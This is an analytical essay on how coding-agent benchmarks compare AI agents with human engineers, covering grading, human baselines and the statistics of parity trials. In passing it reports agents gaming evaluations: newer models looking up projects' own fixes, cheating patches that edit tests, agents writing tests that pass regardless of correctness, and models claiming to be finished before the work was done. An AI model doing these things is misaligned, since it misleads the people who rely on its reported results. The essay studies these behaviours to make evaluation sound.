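Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents. It also ran the tests for its own leaderboard. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its results from Cognition's data. Different models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check the criteria.

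Cognition says that FrontierCode's false acceptance rate is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. SWE-bench Pro is a weak baseline, since OpenAI judged about 30% of its tasks broken. FrontierCode's tasks also come from well-known public repositories, so they do not test agents on novel codebases.

### A disputed warning message

One published FrontierCode task shows how much can depend on a single blocker. The project is a tool written in C++ for working with JSON schemas, which formally describe how data should look. The agent's task is to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the codebase. The function should add the word "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages.

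The difficulty is in warnings that run over several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s standard error stream. Users see the same text either way, but the maintainer had made the first form a blocker, so Opus's version scored zero.

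The maintainer's preference has a practical reason. A shared function lets a developer change how warnings work by editing one place. Suppose someone adds an option to `LOG_WARNING` that silences warnings. In the maintainer's version, the option hides the whole message, but in Opus's version it hides only the first line and the user still sees the rest. The ticket also called for all warnings to go through the new function, and the later lines of a warning are part of the warning.

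Opus's version is therefore slightly worse engineering, and objecting to it is more than a matter of taste. A preference is closer to taste when nobody can describe a likely future change or input where the difference would matter, as with two equally clear variable names.

Making this fault a blocker is harder to defend. The program works correctly today, the repair takes a few minutes, and the guidelines supplied with the task don't mention multi-line warnings. In ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment, and the author would fix the lines and resubmit. FrontierCode instead gives the change the same score as one that does not compile. Its scores are best read as the share of first attempts that a demanding maintainer could merge without asking for a correction. An agent that often fails this standard may still save its users a lot of work.

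A bug-finding evaluation presented at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, a developer conference, excludes style and design preferences to avoid "a debate about taste". It counts only security or logic faults with a concrete consequence, such as a crash or lost data. Under that rule, the Opus version would have no faults. The results would be easier to agree on, but they would miss damage that builds up slowly as a codebase becomes harder to change.

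### Questions, tests and refactoring

Senior engineers also do work other than fixing bugs and adding features. *SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, tests agents on three kinds of this work, with 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. In 124 tasks the agent answers a question about a codebase, in 90 it writes tests for existing code, and in 70 it refactors (reorganises code without changing what it does). Experts wrote new tasks for the benchmark, and a language model grades the answers and changes against the experts' lists of criteria.

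Codex with GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of the tasks on average, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 41.9%. Each passed only 29.2% of the tasks in all three attempts, so a user running the same task again could easily get a different result.

Many of the questions require the agent to run the software. In one, a user of the load-testing tool k6 sees connection times of exactly zero after the first request and suspects a measurement bug. The correct answer is that later requests reuse the first connection, so there is no connection time to measure. An agent that accepts the user's theory will look for a bug that doesn't exist. On Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for codebase questions in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 29.0% of the questions with its full tools and 16.1% when it could only search and read files, and so couldn't run the code.

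These pass rates look low partly because an answer has to meet every criterion. If an agent met each of ten criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all ten on only 43% of the questions. A pass rate of about 40% therefore does not mean most of the answers' content was wrong.

For the test-writing tasks, the software replaces the code under test with a version that does nothing and checks that the agent's tests fail. GPT-5.4 failed this check on paperless-ngx, a document management system. The disabled function always returned zero. GPT-5.4 had tested it with messages the program had already processed, for which zero is the right answer, so its tests passed on the disabled code too. Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found that agents wrote many tests, some of which passed whether or not the code worked.

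The refactoring results are the closest to METR's. With tests as the only check, every model that Raghavendra and colleagues compared in one simple harness would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. Their rates for meeting the written criteria were about 15 to 40 points lower. A common fault was unfinished work. One ticket asked for a new method to replace two old ones in k6, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method without removing the old ones. Such leftover code does not always break a test, but the next engineer has to work out which version the program uses.

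SWE Atlas has some of the same weaknesses as the other benchmarks. The projects are public, and in July 2026 Scale Labs reported on its *SWE Atlas* page for test writing that newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, had started looking up the projects' own fixes. Scale Labs changed the dataset to prevent this. The main results also don't include engineers' scores on the same tasks, so they can't show how far 43.5% is from a senior engineer's score.

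### Subjective and shifting standards

One objection to this kind of grading is that maintainers disagree with each other. The benchmarks' developers accept that to some extent. Lu and colleagues call the design of such criteria "inherently subjective", and a member of the FrontierCode team wrote in a Hacker News thread started by streamer45 that the tasks were meant to capture maintainers' "opinion & taste".

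Disagreement alone cannot explain METR's result. If maintainers refused a third of good changes more or less at random, this should affect engineers and agents about equally, but the same maintainers accepted a much larger share of the human changes. Random strictness makes the estimate less precise, whereas a systematic bias would favour one side, for example if maintainers disliked code that looked model-written. METR hid whether each change came from a human or an agent to reduce that risk, but couldn't remove it.

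One maintainer's personal preferences are a more serious problem, and the remedy is to have several people judge the same change. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn but split the changes between them, so the study doesn't show how often they would have agreed. FrontierCode has other experts review each maintainer's criteria. Each task's author also tries to write a correct solution that differs from the reference, to check that the criteria accept it. These checks should remove the most idiosyncratic demands, although they didn't remove the LOG_WARNING blocker.

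FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers apply in daily work. Cognition says that in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged change. The criteria might therefore reject some changes that maintainers accepted. *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no score for human engineers, so it is unclear how Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 45.5% on version 2.0, compares with good engineers new to the code. It would be close to them if they scored 50%, but far behind if they scored 90%.

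METR warns that maintainers' standards could also shift substantially as agents write and review more of the code in open-source projects. Maintainers might care less about readability if they expect an agent to make the next edit, or they might become stricter because agents can produce changes faster than people can review them. Some of the human changes that METR's maintainers refused may have met an older standard.

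A shift like this makes it risky to compare an acceptance rate from 2025 with one from 2028. It matters less for parity, as long as the same reviewers judge the agent's and the engineers' changes in the same period. The reviewers should also record their reasons, as METR's maintainers did. If maintainers later stop caring about style, anyone can exclude the refusals over style and still count the refusals of changes that left the bug in place or broke something else.

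## Choosing and measuring the human engineers

A claim of parity requires scores for both agents and engineers, but most coding benchmarks report only agent scores. Their developers rarely ask engineers to do the same tasks under the same conditions, and cost is one likely reason. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 3,495 agent runs on 100 tasks in ten days. If two engineers each spent a working day on every task, their work would take 200 days of skilled labour.

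### Why a reference solution is not a human score

ExpertCrowd-SWE comes from Toptal, a network of freelance engineers. For each task, an engineer who knows a codebase well writes a ticket, a reference solution and a list of weighted criteria. The software that assembles the task rejects it unless the reference solution scores 100% and the untouched code scores 0. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 67.3%.

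The 33-point gap between Opus 5.5 and the reference solutions does not show how it compares with engineers. The 100% shows only that the criteria accept one known solution, whose author picked the problem, wrote the criteria and could revise everything until it agreed. No second engineer worked from the ticket alone. The median ticket has 148 words and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, so a skilled engineer could easily miss something. Opus 5.5 would be 28 points behind an engineer who scored 95% and 7 points ahead of one who scored 60%.

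Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. This lowers the models' scores but may not lower engineers' scores as much. If Toptal now had a group of people do the same tasks, the comparison would probably make agents look worse than they are on ordinary tickets.

*sudo L7*, a benchmark named after a job grade, has the same gap. L7 is the grade Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026) give to staff engineers, who rank above senior ones. They took 38 of their 60 tasks from private production codebases, which makes theirs one of the better tests on unfamiliar code. The top model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts, and they conclude that agents "do not yet reliably act like staff engineers".

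However, no staff engineer attempted the tasks. To pass a task, an attempt must meet all of the roughly six criteria in the two most serious classes. An engineer who met each of six criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass 0.9⁶ = 53% of tasks, which is about Fable 5.2's score. Every task also began with a place where a frontier model had failed, so the selection again biases the results against the models.

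### Newcomers and maintainers

Engineers' results depend heavily on how well they know the code. Kwa and colleagues saw this with five recent issues from one of METR's internal repositories, one of which they split in two. The repository's maintainers had already resolved the issues as part of their job. Outside contractors then tried some of them, and so did three models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1 from late 2024.

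Maintainers scored the results as they would a pull request. A change got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor corrections first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework. Contractors' times are available for four tickets:

| Ticket | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step stops with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 0.875 |
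| A statistical resampling step ignores the weights of runs | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Second half of the divided issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 | 0.85 |
| Simple comments needed in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often had to look up the repository's tools, such as DVC, which tracks versions of data. The models did not have this problem, but they had trouble processing enough of the surrounding code. The ratio is rough because it comes from four tickets in one repository, but even a third of the measured difference would matter.

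The choice of human engineers could easily reverse a parity verdict. Suppose an agent, a codebase's maintainers and contractors new to the codebase all attempt the same four tickets with a 30-minute deadline. The agent produces acceptable changes for two tickets, the maintainers finish all four, and the contractors finish none. The agent beats the contractors by 50 percentage points and trails the maintainers by 50.

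A longer deadline narrows the difference but does not remove it. Given as much time as they needed, the contractors averaged 0.75. If all the maintainers' changes score 1, an agent that averaged 0.80 would be 5 points ahead of the contractors, who were new to the codebase, and 20 points behind the maintainers. A headline could describe either result as a comparison with "experienced engineers".

METR bases its time horizons on how long newcomers take. In a talk about METR's research, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) likens the people METR timed to a skilled engineer in the first day or week of a job. Becker points out that someone who knows the work well may finish much faster, which reduces the model's apparent advantage. In METR's own repository, the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but the maintainers' times badly. No model completed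 the ticket about comments, which took a maintainer five minutes.

Newcomers are still the right comparison for a test on unfamiliar code, but engineers do not stay newcomers. According to Kwa and colleagues, new hires begin to finish onboarding at around one month. If an engineer stays for three years, parity with newcomers covers roughly the first of those 36 months.

Engineers new to the code are therefore a good comparison for a company that needs one repair in a system it has just bought. A company deciding whether to replace someone on an established team needs a comparison with engineers who have worked in the code for months.

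### METR's human testers

The testers behind METR's time horizons were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recruited them to calibrate its tasks and did not present them as senior engineers, and some companies would not give that title to someone with five years of experience. The testers and METR's own staff, who did the tasks that take under a minute, made over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

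On HCAST, the set that supplied most of the longer tasks, the testers worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating and excluded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It paid testers bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, testers had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and they were allowed to use AI. METR's figures therefore mix people working with and without AI.

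A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful testers' times. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. The recorded times also include overhead, such as reading instructions or working out how to submit. In 50 recordings the researchers watched, this took people between a quarter and three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

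Failed attempts do not affect a task's length. METR kept 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460. If one tester finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, its length is two hours. On the longest tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that those lengths are too short and that the models' horizons are therefore too low.

They left the failures out because many came from people who lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted. The pay made this worse, because a stuck tester could often earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to another task.

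Counting the failures would have produced a different error. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the testers by the same method as for the models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay the testers for up to eight hours per task. Taken at face value, that figure would mean that o3, with a horizon of nearly two hours, had already overtaken these professionals in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with a model's. In a parity trial with the same pay scheme, the agent could appear equal to the engineers because they had good financial reasons to give up.

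### Every's Senior Engineer Benchmark

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests people and models on the same production codebase. The codebase belongs to Proof, an online document editor run by Every, a media and software company. After its launch, Proof crashed repeatedly and left users unable to open their documents. Several parts of the system, including database records, repair routines and the live document, could change what counted as the current text. A good rewrite makes one of them the authority, sends every edit through it and deletes the rest.

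Two senior engineers rewrote a frozen copy of the code and scored 96 and 89 out of 100. Each model started from the same copy and the same opening prompt, which complains about "vibecoded slop" (careless AI-written code) and asks for a plan. After that, the instructions differed:

| Who did the rewrite | Score | Instructions after the opening prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First senior engineer | 96 | Not reported |
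| Claude Fable 5 | 91 | Build the rewrite, run the tests and check every stated rule against the code |
| Second senior engineer | 89 | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63 | Complete the switch, remove the old paths and check the live editor |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5 | Carry out a plan by Claude Opus 4.7, then recheck after two challenges to incomplete claims |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5 | Continue after help from the operator, then review the work afresh |

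Fable 5 scored 1.5 points below the engineers' average of 92.5, which would be within a 5-point margin. But it received a follow-up instruction to check its rules against the code and tests, and proof of correctness is worth 25 points in the rubric. Fable 5 earned 24 of those points, while Opus 4.8 earned 14.

Differences in the prompts can't fully explain the scores. Opus 4.8 got only 8 of the 17 points for leaving no old paths behind, even though Every had told it to remove them. These category scores are uncertain, because Every reconstructed them afterwards to add up to each model's official total.

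GPT-5.5's total includes 16.5 of the 20 points for the plan, although Opus 4.7 wrote the plan. Opus 4.7's own run scored 12.5 in that category. GPT-5.5 earned 46 of the other 80 points. Every also pushed several of the models to continue after they reported that they were finished. In a parity trial of an agent that works alone, this would have to count as human help.

The leaderboard shows one selected run per model, so nobody can tell how much a second run would differ. Grading is another source of error. Two AI graders gave Opus 4.7's run scores of 29 and 38, a 9-point difference that is larger than the gap between Fable 5's score and either engineer's.

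The two human scores are a weak baseline. Every used these rewrites to calibrate the rubric, so a score in the mid-90s means "senior" because one of these engineers scored there. A third engineer with a sound but different design might lose points for differing from both. Two people are also too few to represent senior engineers in general. With scores of 89 and 96, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 44 points in each direction, well past the top of the scale. Every doesn't report how long the two engineers worked, whether they used AI or how well they already knew Proof.

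One codebase also cannot represent unfamiliar code in general. Proof is a young product, and its editor is built on ProseMirror and Yjs, two widely used public libraries. An agent could do well there and struggle with a 20-year-old billing system. The benchmark is better evidence of a difference between models. Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 are 57.5 points apart, far more than the graders' disagreement, although the follow-up instructions and effort settings may account for some of the gap.

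### Anthropic's hiring test

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's November 2025 launch post, makes one of the strongest claims comparing a model with people on the same work. Anthropic gives applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making code run faster, a difficult take-home test. According to the company, Opus 4.5 scored higher within the two-hour limit than any candidate ever had.

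According to a footnote, this result came from running several attempts in parallel and selecting among them. Each candidate had one attempt. The model matched the best candidate when it ran in Claude Code without a time limit.

Two months later, Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, described the test in detail in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Hume had designed it in late 2023. Candidates speed up a program on a simulated chip, and the score is the number of clock cycles the program needs. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, at first with a four-hour limit.

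Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them, so Hume moved the starting point to where that model began to struggle. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly to make scheduling easier. This version had been in use for only several months when Opus 4.5 took it, so Opus 4.5 probably beat far fewer than 1,000 candidates.

Candidates were allowed to use AI. The best human result within two hours came from someone who had relied heavily on Claude 4, so Opus 4.5 was being compared with an engineer using an older Claude. In an informal session, Opus 4.5 first stopped at a limit that it wrongly treated as final. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it got past that limit and matched the best candidate at about 1,790 cycles. In Anthropic's harness, it reached 1,579 cycles in two hours.

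People did better with more time. Hume reports that the fastest human solution ever submitted is still substantially ahead of anything Claude has achieved, including its result of 1,363 cycles after many hours in an improved harness. Candidates typically spent half of the two-hour test reading and understanding the problem, but that hour would be only 12.5% of an eight-hour working day. A short limit therefore favours faster readers, and an employer would learn more about who does the better work from a longer test.

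Hume then tried to write a test that Opus 4.5 could not pass. He first tried a difficult memory problem from his own work, which the model solved after he let it think for longer. He suspected that it had learned from the many engineers who had struggled with the same problem. He next tried puzzles with a tiny, very unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the one he gave it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could outperform it.

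This fits the idea that people keep an advantage on unfamiliar problems. But Hume chose the puzzles because the model failed on them, so we can't use them to estimate how large that advantage is across unfamiliar problems in general.

Both versions of the test are self-contained. A candidate does not have to find the relevant code among hundreds of thousands of lines, interpret a vague ticket, avoid breaking a colleague's feature or satisfy a maintainer. The simulator measures every improvement immediately. Anthropic says in its launch post that the test does not cover collaboration, communication or instincts developed over years. Hume says that the team's engineers now mostly debug difficult problems, design systems, analyse performance, find ways to verify correctness and simplify Claude's code. He considers this work hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

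A hiring test can also predict job performance for people without predicting it for models. One early high scorer, for example, soon worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. People who do well on the test tend to have other skills the job needs. A model can do well without having those skills, so the same score is weaker evidence that it could do the job.

### A 2026 study with people and models on the same tasks

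Apart from Every's test on a single codebase, no published 2026 study appears to have given engineers and agents the same repository tickets. The closest study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), is in AI research and tested how well people and models choose experiments and interpret the results. It recruited 24 experts, and at least two attempted each of the eight tasks. To reach a given result, the best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

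Much of the study's design would carry over to software engineering, though its results do not. Each expert had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field before starting. People and models then had the same limits on computing and working time. A separate coding agent carried out every experiment and was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

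A parity trial would need to change the human baseline that Jaffe and Sherburn used. They compared each model's average over several runs with the best human attempt on each task. With 24 experts and eight tasks, that is the best of about three attempts. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the human baseline would be 8.5 points above the average expert's score. Opus 5.5's lead is more impressive against this higher baseline, but an agent as good as a typical senior engineer could fail a parity trial with a 5-point margin.

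### A specification for the human arm

The following arrangement would test the claim about newcomers on private codebases:

| Choice | Main human arm |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Engineers who have led work on a production codebase, know the main language and frameworks, and have never seen this code |
| Time to learn the code | One paid day before the first ticket, then one working day per ticket |
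| Tools | Editor, debugger, local tests and saved documentation, without AI |
| Pay | A full day's fee for each ticket, plus a bonus if maintainers accept the change |
| Feedback | Visible tests and the project's automatic checks, with review comments only after the first grading |
| Grading | Two maintainers judge each change separately without knowing its author |

Requiring experience with the main frameworks avoids some of the delays that METR's contractors had. A company would also ask for this experience in a job advertisement. At least two engineers should attempt each ticket, and every attempt should count towards the average. If enough maintainers are available, a few of them can attempt a sample of the tickets as a second comparison, but they should not grade those tickets.

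After the learning day, the engineers still fit Becker's description of a newcomer. The agent should get the same documents and the chance to write notes for itself beforehand. Each engineer should do no more than about three tickets in one codebase, in random order, because by the tenth ticket they are no longer new to it. The researchers should report the learning time separately, since a company with a single ticket would pay for all of it.

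It is hard to keep engineers from using AI, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Giving them saved documentation instead of web search avoids this, and screen recordings show whether they kept to the rule. Engineers who use agents every day may be out of practice at working without them, so the learning day should include a practice ticket. A second group should get the same pay and tickets but be free to use any agent.

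Paying engineers a full day's fee for each ticket removes the reward for giving up early, provided they can't start another paid ticket that day. Hourly pay would encourage slow work. The bonus should depend on the maintainers' verdict, since a bonus for beating other engineers' times would encourage hasty work.

An engineer who submits nothing has failed the ticket, and so has an agent that runs out of time or steps. Benchmarks do not always apply this rule to agents. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that hit a limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, and Heiner and colleagues repeated attempts that reached five hours. The researchers running the trial can repeat an attempt after a power cut or an illness if they write down the permitted reasons beforehand.

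The main score should come from the first submission, before anyone has answered questions or commented on the code. Both the engineer and the agent can state their assumptions in the pull request. Reviewers can then send one round of comments and grade the revised versions separately. This would show whether the agent's mistakes can be corrected in minutes or remain after review.

Graders should know the codebase. When Kwa and colleagues had several people score the same changes, maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91% and contractors' at 50 to 60%. Graders also need to work independently. Two engineers in the sudo L7 study agreed on 85% of verdicts, but that figure may be inflated because both had seen the AI graders' answer before giving their own wherever the AI graders were unanimous. Because the same maintainers judge both arms, the engineers' acceptance rate is the baseline, and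 the comparison needs no adjustment for a figure like the 68% of human fixes accepted in METR's maintainer study.

To blind the reviewers, the researchers should remove names, timestamps and leftover debugging files, and have engineers and agents describe their changes in the same short form, since agents' descriptions are often easy to recognise. After each verdict, the reviewer should guess whether a person or an agent wrote the change. If people and agents each wrote half the changes and reviewers guess right 80% of the time, the blinding has largely failed. The researchers should then check whether reviewers were harsher on changes they believed an agent had written, including those a person wrote.

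## Running the comparison and reading the numbers

ExpertCrowd-SWE has no human comparison group, but in other ways it resembles a parity trial. Engineers wrote new tickets, and seven models each attempted the same tickets five times. The published results include error margins, which can be used to estimate how large a trial with engineers would have to be.

### Tasks, sandbox and control patches

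The 100 tasks that Vrdoljak and colleagues selected cover 87 projects and 11 languages, and include work on databases, schedulers, compilers and authentication servers. The median ticket is only 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines in four or five files. Each ticket had to describe what its author wanted without describing how to do it, and any fact that a solution needs had to be in the ticket or the repository.

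The agent works offline in a container, an isolated software environment with the project's dependencies already installed. It cannot read later git history or open the directory that holds the reference solution and the grader. Toptal published 24 of the tasks and kept 76 private.

The paper's title calls the codebases "unfamiliar", but 98 of the tasks are changes to public open-source projects. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that the models have probably trained on the code, so only the requested changes are new to them.

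Nearly half of the tasks come with control patches, which test whether the grader classifies changes correctly. Of all the tasks, 35 have a second valid solution that must pass, 30 have a cheating patch that must fail, such as one that edits the tests or recognises their inputs, and 42 have a lazy or empty patch that must score low. These patches check for false rejections as well as false acceptances, which few benchmarks do. But 65 tasks come without a second valid solution, so their graders could reject every approach except the author's without anyone noticing.

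The hardest task, an export feature for a compiler called CirC, may be an example. All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on it. Either the task is very difficult or its grader checks for something that the ticket doesn't lead anyone to do. Having a few engineers attempt the task would help to tell which.

### Computing one score by hand

Each grader has a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. A criterion's score, c, is between 0 and 1, and the basic result is the weighted sum

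W = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Two kinds of rule can lower the score. A gate is a condition with no weight of its own, such as the requirement that the project's existing tests still pass. If any gate fails, the change scores 0. Blockers, which FrontierCode also uses, are less severe here. If a blocker fails, the score is the smaller of W and a cap, which might be 0.60.

Suppose a ticket asks for a way to cancel jobs that are waiting in a queue, and an agent's change gets these results:

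| Criterion | Weight | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled jobs never run | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Users can cancel through the existing interface | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Other jobs keep their place in the queue (blocker) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| The log records each cancellation | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The weighted sum is 0.80, but the failed blocker lowers the score to 0.60. If the agent had also edited the project's tests and the task had a gate against that, the score would be 0.

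A maintainer would refuse a change that scrambles the queue, so its score of 0.60 does not mean it is 60% mergeable. It would score zero on FrontierCode. Requiring full credit can be too strict, however, because it would reject a change that missed only the log entry. That change would score 0.90, and many maintainers would merge it after a short comment.

So neither number gives the share of changes that maintainers would merge, which is what a parity trial should measure. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs, and a failed blocker or gate lowered or zeroed its score on another 14.6%. If maintainers would merge every change in the first group and none in the second, they could merge anywhere from about 27% to 85% of its changes.

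Partial credit helps separate weaker models. The bottom four models earned full credit on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. The definition of success can change a result more than the choice of model does. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 32% or 71% of the stages in a set of coding problems, depending on the definition of "solved". Researchers should therefore choose the definition before the trial, as they do with the margin.

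### Average, best of five and five out of five

The top three models had these results:

| Model | Average score | Average of each task's best run | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 80.9% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 71.4% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 66.7% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |

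Opus 5.5 has the higher average, but Astra is more consistent. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and did so on every attempt for 9 of them, or about a fifth. Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 tasks, and did so on every attempt for 15 of them, or about two-fifths.

An invented pair of agents shows how much an average can hide. Both succeed on half of their attempts. The first always solves the same half of the tasks, while the second has a 50% chance on every task. After five attempts at each task, the first has solved 50% of the tasks at least once and 50% every time. The second has solved 97% at least once and 3% every time. For a task with success probability p and k attempts, the formulas are

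at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

success every time = pᵏ

Benchmarks report the averages of these two quantities as pass@k and pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) treats them as optimistic and pessimistic bounds on an agent's performance. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified on an average attempt, 76.2% in at least one of five attempts and 49.1% in all five. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores on SWE Atlas fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to solve a task in all three attempts rather than at least one.

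A parity claim should use the average score over single attempts, because an engineer submits one solution. A best-of-five score requires a way to identify the best attempt, which the hidden grader provides in ExpertCrowd-SWE. Without that grader, a company would have to pay a maintainer to read five pull requests. A fair human comparison would be the best solution from five engineers. Where good automatic checks can identify the best attempt, running an agent five times is a realistic way to use it, though it costs five times as much.

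Success on all five runs of a ticket matters to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. Engineers can't be tested in exactly the same way, because they would remember their earlier attempts. But if two engineers attempt each ticket, researchers can compare how often both succeed with how often two of the agent's runs both succeed.

High average scores do not guarantee consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. It measures consistency on a single task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The paper also tests whether an agent still succeeds when the request is reworded without changing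 its meaning. A parity trial could do this with little extra work by having a second person reword a sample of the tickets.

### Why new tasks are worth more than reruns

Vrdoljak and colleagues give two 95% intervals for each score. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, with a margin of ±1.9 points for rerunning the same agent on the same 100 tasks and ±4.7 points for running it on another 100 tasks of the same kind. A claim about codebases outside the test requires the second interval.

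Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that explains the difference:

variance of the average score = (B + R / K) / n

Here B is the variance in how hard the tasks are for the agent, R is the variance between runs on the same task, K is the number of runs per task, and n is the number of tasks. Rerunning the agent reduces only the R term, while adding tasks reduces both terms.

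For Opus 5.5, the ±4.7 implies that task scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points. Runs on the same task differ by 13.6 points on average. Putting these numbers into the formula gives roughly the following margins:

| Design | Total runs | Margin on Opus 5.5's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 100 | ±5.3 points |
| 100 tasks, five runs each | 500 | ±4.7 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±4.5 points |
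| 500 tasks, one run each | 500 | ±2.4 points |

Rerunning the same 100 tasks cannot bring the margin much below the one Vrdoljak and colleagues reported. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would halve it. But new tasks take far more work than reruns, because an engineer has to write each one.

Reruns help more when the result is pass or fail, because a single result is weak evidence of an agent's chance of success. In one of Miller's examples, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running each task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half.

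Intervals based on reruns can also be wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest rerun margin of the seven models, ±0.4 points, although its results on the same task vary the most from run to run. That variation implies a margin of at least about ±1.5 points. The published figure comes from only five overall scores, which probably happened to fall close together.

Scores vary enough between identical runs to mislead anyone who compares single runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Small differences early in a run led the agent to try a different solution. Scores varied even at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's word choices.

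A published lead of two or three points may therefore be luck if each system was run only once. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

### A statistical tie is not parity

Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +9.7. Vrdoljak and colleagues call the two models statistically tied because the interval includes zero. A statistical tie does not establish parity, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns computing researchers against concluding that it does. Astra does not meet a 5-point margin for parity because the interval includes deficits of up to 9.7 points.

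The interval for Astra's score minus Opus 5.5's runs from −9.7 to +1.4 points. Astra could be almost 10 points worse, so the data do not rule out a shortfall of more than 5. Opus 5.5 could be at most about 1.4 points worse than Astra, which is within the 5-point limit, so the comparison supports parity only for Opus 5.5.

Parity, as used here, allows the agent to be better than the engineers. Equivalence is stricter. According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), it requires the whole interval to lie between the negative and positive margins. Opus 5.5 and Astra don't meet that requirement with a margin of 5, regardless of the order in which they are compared.

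The interval from −1.4 to +9.7 is a paired interval, calculated from the difference between the two models on each task. Pairing removes variation that affects both models, such as the effect of a ticket that is hard for everyone. If the models had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the interval would be about ±7 points instead of ±5.5. Pairing would help more if the models' task scores were more closely correlated, but the correlation is only 0.42. On 14 of the 100 tasks, their scores differ by at least 40 points, sometimes in Opus 5.5's favour and sometimes in Astra's.

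### How many tasks a parity trial needs

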